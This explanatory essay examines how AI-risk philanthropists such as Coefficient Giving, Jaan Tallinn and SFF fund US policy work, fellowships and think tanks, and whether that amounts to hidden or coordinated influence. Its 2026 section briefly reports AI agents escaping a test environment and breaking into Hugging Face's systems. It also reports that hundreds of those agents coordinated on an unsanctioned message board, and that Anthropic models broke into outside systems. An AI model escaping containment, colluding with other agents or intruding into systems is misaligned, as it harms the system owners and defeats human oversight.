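# Philanthropic funding of AI-risk policy and the charge that it bypasses the public

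## What is being funded, and what does the charge of bypassing the public mean?

Since the late 2010s, a few philanthropic donors have funded US policy work aimed at preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Their money supports staff in congressional offices, research at think tanks, advocacy groups that bring bills to legislators and, by 2026, election campaigns. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Critics say that a wealthy few are setting public policy without asking the public. The donors and the people they fund reply that they do what every interest group does and supply knowledge that legislators lack.

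The dispute reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed the fellows. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Bordelon that government offices should have their own permanent experts, not least so that corporate lobbyists cannot overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Critics of the network accepted that Washington was short of technical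 staff but objected to who was filling the gap.

By September 2026 the dispute had reached the White House. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that President Trump had called fears of AI a hoax and that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump's adviser David Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was pressing for tougher regulation.

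### Why these donors turn to policy

Effective altruism began with ordinary charity. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. AI gets most of the attention, but Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development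 has received much more money for many years.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It greatly raises the stakes of extinction. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer describes how some effective altruists came to hold that losing all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern, so preventing it should come first. But people can worry about a disaster that would kill people now alive without accepting longtermism, and some funders of this work do not call themselves longtermists. "AI-risk donors" is shorthand for all these funders.

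The argument from these beliefs to legislation rests partly on the size of the possible harm and partly on the familiar point that markets can give companies too little reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $10 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. That is roughly all it has a financial reason to spend on prevention, while society has reason to spend up to $10 billion. Customers will not close this gap, because most of the victims would never have bought the product, but a legal rule might.

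Future people are in an even weaker position because they cannot buy, sue or vote. A legislature that answers to present voters will therefore tend to give their interests too little weight. Longtermists conclude that someone alive today has to argue for those interests. The obvious objection is that nobody elected the donors to do this.

### Four channels

Fellowships place policy experts in legislators' offices or government agencies while a nonprofit pays their salaries. Horizon's placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. This is a form of legislative subsidy, meaning free expertise and labour that helps legislators pursue some aims more than others.

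Grants to think tanks pay for the reports and testimony that legislators draw on. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before its 2019 launch. That was unusually large. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, gave a typical funding range of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

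In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill. The sponsor brings a proposal, often with draft text, to a legislator who agrees to introduce it, and the sponsor then campaigns for the bill to pass.

Election spending covers both direct donations to candidates and advertising by independent groups. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, from employees of the AI developer Anthropic by the end of March 2026. By then, AI-related super PACs, which are barred from donating to candidates, had directed about $25 million to congressional races.

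### What the law allows

What a donation can legally fund depends on the organisation that spends it. Most of the rules come from section 501(c) of the US tax code, which *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains for Congress. Super PACs are governed mainly by election law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces.

| Form | Lobbying on legislation | Elections | Names of large donors |
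|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) | Limited | No support for or opposition to candidates | Go to the tax authority, which withholds them from the public |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Generally taxed from the first dollar | No support for or opposition to candidates | Public |
| Social welfare organisation, a 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Allowed if not its primary activity | Generally stay in its own files |
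| Super PAC | Exists for election spending | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Public, though the original source may not be |

The default limit on lobbying by a public charity is vague. Lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges each case on its facts. A charity can choose a numerical test instead. Under the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess and risks losing its exemption if it overspends persistently. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test.

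The legal definition of lobbying leaves out much of what people loosely call lobbying. It covers contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to support or oppose legislation. It generally excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested, discussion of broad social issues that mentions no specific bill, and nonpartisan research. The IRS explains that research qualifies only if it gives readers enough facts to form an independent opinion, so unsupported opinion alone does not qualify. A foundation can therefore usually pay for a think-tank report on AI licensing without paying for lobbying, even if the report reaches a senator.

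Private foundations, which draw their money from few sources, often one family, face stricter rules. A foundation generally owes a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. It can still lawfully support groups that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a foundation that makes a general grant to a charity which, as a small part of its work, seeks changes in state mental health law. The foundation did not earmark the grant for lobbying, so it owes no tax, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying.

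A 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its main business. It may also take part in election campaigns, so long as that is not its primary activity, and this boundary too depends on the facts of each case. The IRS proposed a more definite rule in 2013 but never finalised it, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on a new one. Since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has had to tell the IRS how much each substantial donor gave but not the donor's name, which it must keep on record in case the IRS asks.

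Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts struck down limits on independent election spending and on contributions to groups that only spend independently. They may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, though the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists exceptions, including foreign nationals and federal contractors. They may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* notes that an advertisement counts as coordinated if a candidate requested or suggested it. Super PACs must report their donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), they can name that organisation without naming the people who fund it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* pointed out in 2016.

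One funder can use several of these forms at once. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds among the entities that award the grants the organisation recommends. The staff who investigate those grants work for a separate company. Tuna chairs its board, and Moskovitz is a member. The arrangement is lawful, but how much an outsider can learn about a payment depends on which entity made it.

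### Four claims in one accusation

The bypass charge is that donor-funded influence shapes policy without the public's knowledge, equal participation or consent. People often shorten it to "undemocratic". *The Economist*, in a leader reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, found that kind of attack too crude. It is too crude, because the word combines at least four claims that need different evidence.

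One claim is that the influence is hidden. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy could push Congress toward policies without lawmakers knowing of the conflicts of interest involved. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, called the influence covert. That seems too strong for the fellowships, because Horizon's website showed where its fellows worked and Bordelon drew on it. The weaker claim that hardly any voters would have pieced the connections together still holds, even though a determined reporter could.

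A second claim is that citizens have unequal opportunity for influence, meaning the chance to affect political decisions, as distinct from the right to cast one vote. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compared the donors' network with the loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups that wanted Congress to look at present harms, and judged the alliance far weaker. Defenders instead compare the donors with the industry. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated election groups at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms. Both comparisons are fair, because money that offsets an industry's advantage can still widen the gap in influence between the wealthy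 and everyone else. Some sympathisers also worry that too few groups control the money. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a handful of AI-safety advocacy organisations in Washington with every incentive to protect their own position.

The charge can also mean that donors avoid open contest, in which accountable officials decide in public and opponents can see, answer and reverse the result. In April 2023 a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the document was not yet final, which is a normal reason for discretion. Any licensing law would still have needed votes in both chambers, so the complaint must be about the earlier stage, when staff decide which options a legislator will see.

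Finally, critics may mean that the resulting policy lacks congruence, or agreement with what the public wants, regardless of why officials adopted it. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, likened AI-safety advocates to a Leninist vanguard, an enlightened few who restrict everyone else for their own good. The comparison works only if everyone else disagrees with the advocates. A Politico poll cited in Nolan and Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This weakens Sankar's comparison, but people who fear a danger may not support a particular bill, and a 2026 poll cannot establish what people thought in 2023.

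An invented case shows that one of the claims can hold when the others do not. A retired software executive spends $5 million on a campaign for a state law that would make AI companies report serious accidents. She publishes every payment and tells each legislator who is funding the campaign. The legislature holds public hearings, the industry's trade association testifies against the bill, members vote on the record, and a later legislature can repeal the law. Polls taken before her first payment show that two-thirds of residents wanted such a rule. Her spending is public, the contest is open and the law matches public opinion, so only the claim of inequality holds against her. She got the bill onto the agenda because she had $5 million, and a neighbour who cared just as much about potholes had no comparable chance. A limit on political spending might change that, but a disclosure law would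 not, because she already discloses her payments.

Critics often also accuse the donors of pushing the wrong priorities. Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies. Sacks fears that rules of the kind the donors favour will handicap American firms against China. These objections concern the content of policy more than its legitimacy, because a rule can be wise or foolish whether a legislature adopts it properly or a donor secures it out of public view.

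The two kinds of complaint overlap in one respect. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Congress has very little attention to spare for technology and may act only once before moving on. If he is right, donors who focus that attention on catastrophic risks take it from people with other concerns, so the argument about priorities is also partly about who sets the agenda.

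## Which donors pay for AI-risk policy work, and do their shared ties amount to coordination?

Coefficient Giving is the largest AI-risk donor by published figures, and its spending on AI is on course to grow sixfold in two years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to all causes, including malaria vaccines and farm animals, only just passed $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About a fifth of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

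Much of the AI money has little to do with policy. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Technical safety research received $157 million in 2025. If the two published figures count such research in the same way, at most $194 million of that year's AI total went to other work, of which policy was only a part. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page, which describes a fund that has made more than 570 grants, lists governance and policy as one of four kinds of work but gives no separate total for it. The public grant lists are also incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* was compiled from those lists, and its compiler could not say how much the nonpublic grants came to.

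Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives on a smaller scale. *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* puts his grants for that year at $51 million, against a commitment of $42 million. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which invites applications in rounds. The 2019 to 2024 rounds listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus the 2025 round, total about $146 million, though some of that went to causes other than AI and some came from other donors. SFF estimated another $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

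The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has an unusually formal way of choosing grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the 2025 round, in which twelve evaluators judged the applications. For each applicant, an evaluator drew a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grew. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the curves into proposed grants, which he could adjust. The recommended grants totaled $34.3 million.

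Nine of the twelve evaluators agreed to be named. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1.6 million in the same round. Their own panel of six recommended only $46,000 of that, and a separate panel of three recommended almost all the rest. So the two do not seem to have voted the money to their own institute, but the field is small, and some of the people who assess grants also apply for them.

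The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It has had its own fortune since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $660 million.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. The fund collapsed with FTX that November. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, and critics of effective altruism have brought him up ever since.

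### How much think tanks depend on the money

The grants that matter most for policy go to research organisations that advise Congress and the federal agencies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports the Open Philanthropy grants in the table, except the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The text of that grant appears on the *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* page of Longterm Wiki, a third-party site. SFF's announcement lists the other grants in the table.

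| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Open Philanthropy | Several grants | Risks from advanced AI, including a 2020 grant for the researcher Paul Scharre |
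| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | April 2023, risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $10 million | May 2023, biosecurity |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Open Philanthropy | $11.5 million | 2025, general support over two years |
| AI Policy Institute | SFF | $1.6 million | 2025, general support |
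| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | SFF | $1.0 million | 2025, general support |
| Foundation for American Innovation | SFF | $0.8 million | 2025, general support |

A donor's influence over a think tank depends more on what would happen if the funding stopped than on the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money in 2023, so CSET could hardly have survived losing it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), one of the harshest critiques of RAND, faults it for getting more than half its funding from the federal government. But that funding also means that no private donor could close RAND down. A donor could still matter a great deal to one research centre inside RAND, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the two Open Philanthropy grants of 2023 at his discretion.

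All three of the larger think tanks told Bordelon that they were independent. CSET's spokesperson said the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers concentrate on harms AI is already causing. CNAS's spokesperson said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources. RAND's spokesperson cited strict guidelines against funders influencing its findings. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it funded many groups that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Such statements are hard to check from outside, since a think tank that had changed its conclusions to please a donor would say the same things. It would be better evidence of independence if a donor renewed a think tank's grant after disliking one of its reports.

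SFF at least tries to limit how much recipients depend on it. It made about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which a group can collect only if other donors give too, and it lists recipients' independence among its reasons. The grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, also shows that the funding isn't limited to one side of politics.

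### Why the industry's lobbying bill is not a fair comparison

Defenders of the donors usually point to what the technology industry spends on lobbying. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying firms received a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

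Coefficient Giving's $351 million for the same year is nearly three times the industry's lobbying figure, but the comparison doesn't show that the industry was outspent on influencing policy. Coefficient Giving's total includes grants for technical work, such as paying engineers to test how a model behaves, which is not an attempt to change a law. It also counts multi-year grants in full when they are committed. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, received $68 million to cover three years.

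Defenders prefer to count only registered lobbying on both sides. This comparison has the opposite fault, because it makes the donors look tiny. The legal definition of lobbying leaves out most of what they fund, even a think-tank report that matters more to a senator's aide than a lobbyist's visit does. The $130 million also leaves out what the industry pays for research, trade associations and advertising.

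The lobbying total is also hard to interpret because a lobbying return gives one sum for a client's work on several subjects, so an analyst has to decide how much of it to attribute to AI. AI companies also lobby for different policies. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases in lobbying spending in 2025, and Anthropic has supported some of the rules that the AI-risk donors want. A fair comparison would use the same kind of spending on both sides, such as donations to think tanks that publish on AI, but no such figures exist for the field as a whole. Industry very likely has more money to spend on influence, given the size of the companies, but the usual pair of figures does not establish this.

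### RAND and the licensing proposal

The best-documented case of quiet influence is a licensing proposal by Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist. He wanted Congress to require licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. On April 19, 2023, he emailed the proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He asked them to keep it offline and told them it was not a RAND report. By his own account, he had already shown it to congressional staffers of both parties.

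RAND's explanation that the document was not yet final is weak, because 40 legislative aides had already seen the draft, and aides can start using an idea well before its author considers it finished. Opponents of licensing who didn't know about the proposal could not have argued against it to those aides.

Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant for research on AI risk probably did not produce the proposal. The grant came in April, and a detailed plan that had reached 40 offices by April 19 was probably in progress before the grant could have paid for it. It seems more likely that the donor and the researcher already agreed. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the year's grants had no bearing on its recommendations, and nobody has produced a message or a grant condition that contradicts him.

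The argument soon became public, so anyone who disagreed could reply to it. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fright. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, but Congress has not enacted a licensing scheme.

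RAND seems to have had more effect on the executive branch. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October. The report relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew about the drafting. The provisions RAND advanced included a requirement that developers of the most powerful systems report to the government. RAND's role here is harder to defend as open contest than the licensing proposal, because an executive order needs no hearing or vote in Congress. But RAND has advised federal agencies since the 1940s, and the president was accountable for the order. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

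In December 2023, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute. Press reports had named RAND as a likely partner. The committee leaders asked how the agency would choose outside groups to fund, and they complained that research on AI safety was often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. Their letter is a small example of the scrutiny that critics say is missing, because elected members of both parties were asking about the network on the record.

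The episode supports the complaint about secrecy better than the one about control. The public learned of Alstott's proposal six months late, from a journalist, but no public evidence shows that a donor told him to circulate it.

### The attacks of 2026

For three years, the dispute over this funding was mainly among AI researchers, ethics watchdogs and a few reporters. In the autumn of 2026 it became a campaign theme for the Trump administration, after two events had drawn wide public attention to AI safety. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies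 to slow down together.

The administration responded by attacking the movement behind the warnings. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to make a more specific charge, that organisations linked to effective altruism acted as a single operation to produce regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

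A memo circulated in the White House in the week of September 21. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), which draws on a copy of the memo, identifies its author only as a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. He wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families", mocking the movement's interest in animal suffering. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", he described the personal ties between the Amodei family and the movement's institutions. He also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly link Amodei to any of them.

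The memo is good evidence of what Trump's advisers thought would persuade him, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about the donors because it relies on association throughout. Amodei has denied being a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Those denials do not settle much either, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and a person can share a movement's friends and funders without accepting its name.

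Sankar's comparison with Leninism was more thoughtful. The argument, as Yáñez-Richards reported it for the Spanish news agency EFE, is that the new vanguard claims special knowledge of where humanity will probably go, much as the old one claimed to know where history was bound to go. This is a fair warning about people who think their forecasts entitle them to rule. But Lenin's party also had a central committee whose decisions bound its members, and Sankar offers no equivalent among the AI-risk donors. People who read the same forecasts and reach the same conclusion are much more loosely connected than the members of a party.

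*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Blaze, attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had agreed to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The article noted that METR grew out of a group led by a former housemate of Amodei's and that METR's chief executive was close to effective altruism as a student. It inferred "opportunities for evaluation bias" from these ties. That inference is reasonable, and an auditor with such ties should declare them. But showing actual bias would require finding something wrong in METR's findings, and the article does not discuss any of them.

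Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, took the same approach to advocacy groups and to journalists supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell does have a public link to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through SFF, which he helps fund and which recommended $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025. But Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that ran *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That article showed that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) on the AI-safety side, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. Its publication suggests that Tallinn's money did not prevent Transformer from scrutinizing AI-safety groups.

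### Checking the Stanford Review's investigation

The fullest version of the coordination claim appeared in October 2026 in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper. Its writers say they found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. They argue from a timeline, and most of the dates are not in dispute:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
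|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the break-in |
| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduce AI bills |
| July 28 | 1,300 employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, publish an investigation of the break-in |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
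| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay, and the heads of three rival companies endorse it within hours |

The Review lists connections beside each event: who funded the organisation, who once worked where, who had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, who shared a flat and who dated whom. It includes no replies from the people it accuses.

Some of the alleged funding links are real. *Pacing the Frontier* had organisational support from two nonprofits, including Encode AI, for which SFF recommended $516,000 in 2025. Redwood depends heavily on the donors. Coefficient Giving reports that its staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and it mentions the Hugging Face investigation with some pride. Readers of that investigation would want to know about this funding.

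The Review is also wrong to say that Tallinn founded and currently leads both SFF and FLI. He was one of several founders of FLI, but he does not lead it. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive, Max Tegmark as chair, and Tallinn as an ordinary board member. The mistake matters because it makes two funders with separate money and management look like one man's operation. The claim is closer to the truth for SFF, because Tallinn funded its 2025 round and had the final say on the grants.

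The Review says that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and gain unauthorised access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Review also says that Lieu and Obernolte took donations "from Anthropic". Federal law forbids companies to give to candidates, so sums listed under a company's name come from its employees or from a committee its employees fund. That connection may still be worth knowing about.

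The personal ties are the weakest evidence of coordination. Page Hedley, who helps lead the other nonprofit behind the letter, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed in 2022, before Hedley joined. His colleague Steven Adler gave to a super PAC in the Public First Action network, and the Review treats this as following Anthropic's lead because Anthropic is the network's main funder. But Transformer examined the accounts and found that Anthropic's $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, so the money reaching the super PACs came from other donors. Adler had also worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and that doesn't fit an alleged plot to slow it down.

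The Review has a point about Coxon's resignation. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he had obviously briefed the paper in advance. His account was new and had no followers, yet three people in the AI-safety world shared the thread within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that defends Sacks's account, names the third as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and adds that an employee of Coefficient Giving was the fourteenth person to quote the thread, about 27 minutes after it was posted.

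It is more likely than not that some of the early sharers knew what was coming, although the *Journal* story was already online and anyone who had read it could have looked for Coxon's account. Sacks is probably right in his narrow claim that the message first spread through an existing advocacy network. People who resign in protest usually tell sympathetic contacts and a newspaper beforehand because they want to be heard.

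That evidence supports a planned announcement by one man with some help from friends. The Review's much broader charge requires that the same people were behind the bills, the letter, the investigation and Amodei's essay, and the timeline does not support that. OpenAI's own agents caused the July incident, and OpenAI disclosed it. Lieu cited the break-in in his press release as his reason for acting. Obernolte introduced an amended version of an existing bill, so work on it must have begun before the break-in. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing companies and do not depend on grants from Tallinn, supported the essay. Even *Follow the Power*, which firmly sides with Sacks, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

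### What shared ties can and cannot show

A tie between groups is evidence that someone is directing them only if the tie would be less likely without that direction. In a field with few funders, most ties don't meet this condition. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of the groups working on AI risk take money from the same donor. Three groups picked at random would then all share that donor about 73% of the time. If three groups that reacted quickly to a news story have a donor in common, that is therefore only weak evidence that someone directed their response.

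The critics' method of inferring coordination from shared ties can also be applied to the critics themselves. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987 and later co-founded Palantir, where Sankar is chief technology officer. Sacks worked on the Review as a student and wrote a book with Thiel. Within about six weeks in 2026, Sacks, Sankar and the Review all attacked effective altruism in similar terms. The more likely explanation is that people with a similar outlook found each other decades ago and still agree, but by the Review's standards this is a network using a resignation for its own purposes.

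*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping groups that came together through effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. It traces how this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read the forum, take a career adviser's suggestion, win a small essay prize and end up in a policy job, having picked up the community's assumptions along the way without anyone giving them orders.

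Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused, and that outsiders need to understand this to judge the claims. If they are right, a senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a nonprofit and a fellow in her own office may believe she has three independent opinions when all three come from one conversation. Shared ties can cause this problem without any conspiracy. The remedy is for each adviser to state who funds them and where the argument comes from.

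There is some evidence that donors also wanted disagreement. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A funder that wanted only loyal grantees would be unlikely to do this. But the fund still chose the question and would have judged the answers.

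If donors were directing their grantees, the evidence would be different. Grant agreements might require recipients to back a particular bill or let the donor edit a report before publication. Private messages might show a programme officer telling grantees what to post and when. It would also be suggestive if a group lost its funding soon after taking a position the donor disliked, particularly if this happened more than once. None of the accusers of 2026 has published evidence of this kind. It may exist, since outsiders cannot read the donors' email, but people who allege a premeditated campaign have the burden of producing it.

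The critics have stronger evidence of concealment than of coordination. Alstott asked people to keep his proposal offline. Public First Action does not name the people whose money it passes on, and Coefficient Giving does not list all its grants. But most of the funding links in the Stanford Review's article come from pages that the donors and their grantees put online themselves.

The harder cases fall between giving orders and merely sharing a view, as when a donor shapes a field by deciding who gets to work in it. Tallinn publishes his priorities before each round, so applicants know what he is looking for. Coefficient Giving goes further. Its staff write that they consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think are missing, and that they press existing grantees to propose bigger plans. In 2022 Open Philanthropy in effect created Horizon in this way. In his 2026 letter,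 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, implied that the temptation to direct grantees is real when he warned staff against the trap of thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

Choosing which groups to fund can produce much of the effect of giving them orders. If a donor funds twenty groups that favour strict rules and none that oppose them, legislators will hear from twenty groups that sincerely want strict rules. The groups could truthfully say that nobody had instructed them, but critics would be right that one donor's judgement had decided how many of them there were.

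## How do donor-funded fellowships in Congress work, and do they create a conflict of interest?

Critics of the AI-risk donors often bring up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government, because a fellow can work inside a senator's office and may be the aide who decides whether to read a think tank's report.

### From application to a desk in Congress

The application deadline for Horizon's 2027 cohort was August 30, 2026. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They need to know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology well but do not need policy experience. They choose among Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, but junior fellows, who typically have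 less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks.

Training runs from January to March and is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in technology policy. In April and May they look for a host. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

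Work usually starts in the summer and lasts a year, with the possibility of a second. Horizon pays the salary and the office directs the work. Base pay is $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new grade for people with long experience. Both also receive $20,000 in stipends for benefits and professional development. In 2023, base pay for most fellows was $105,000. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

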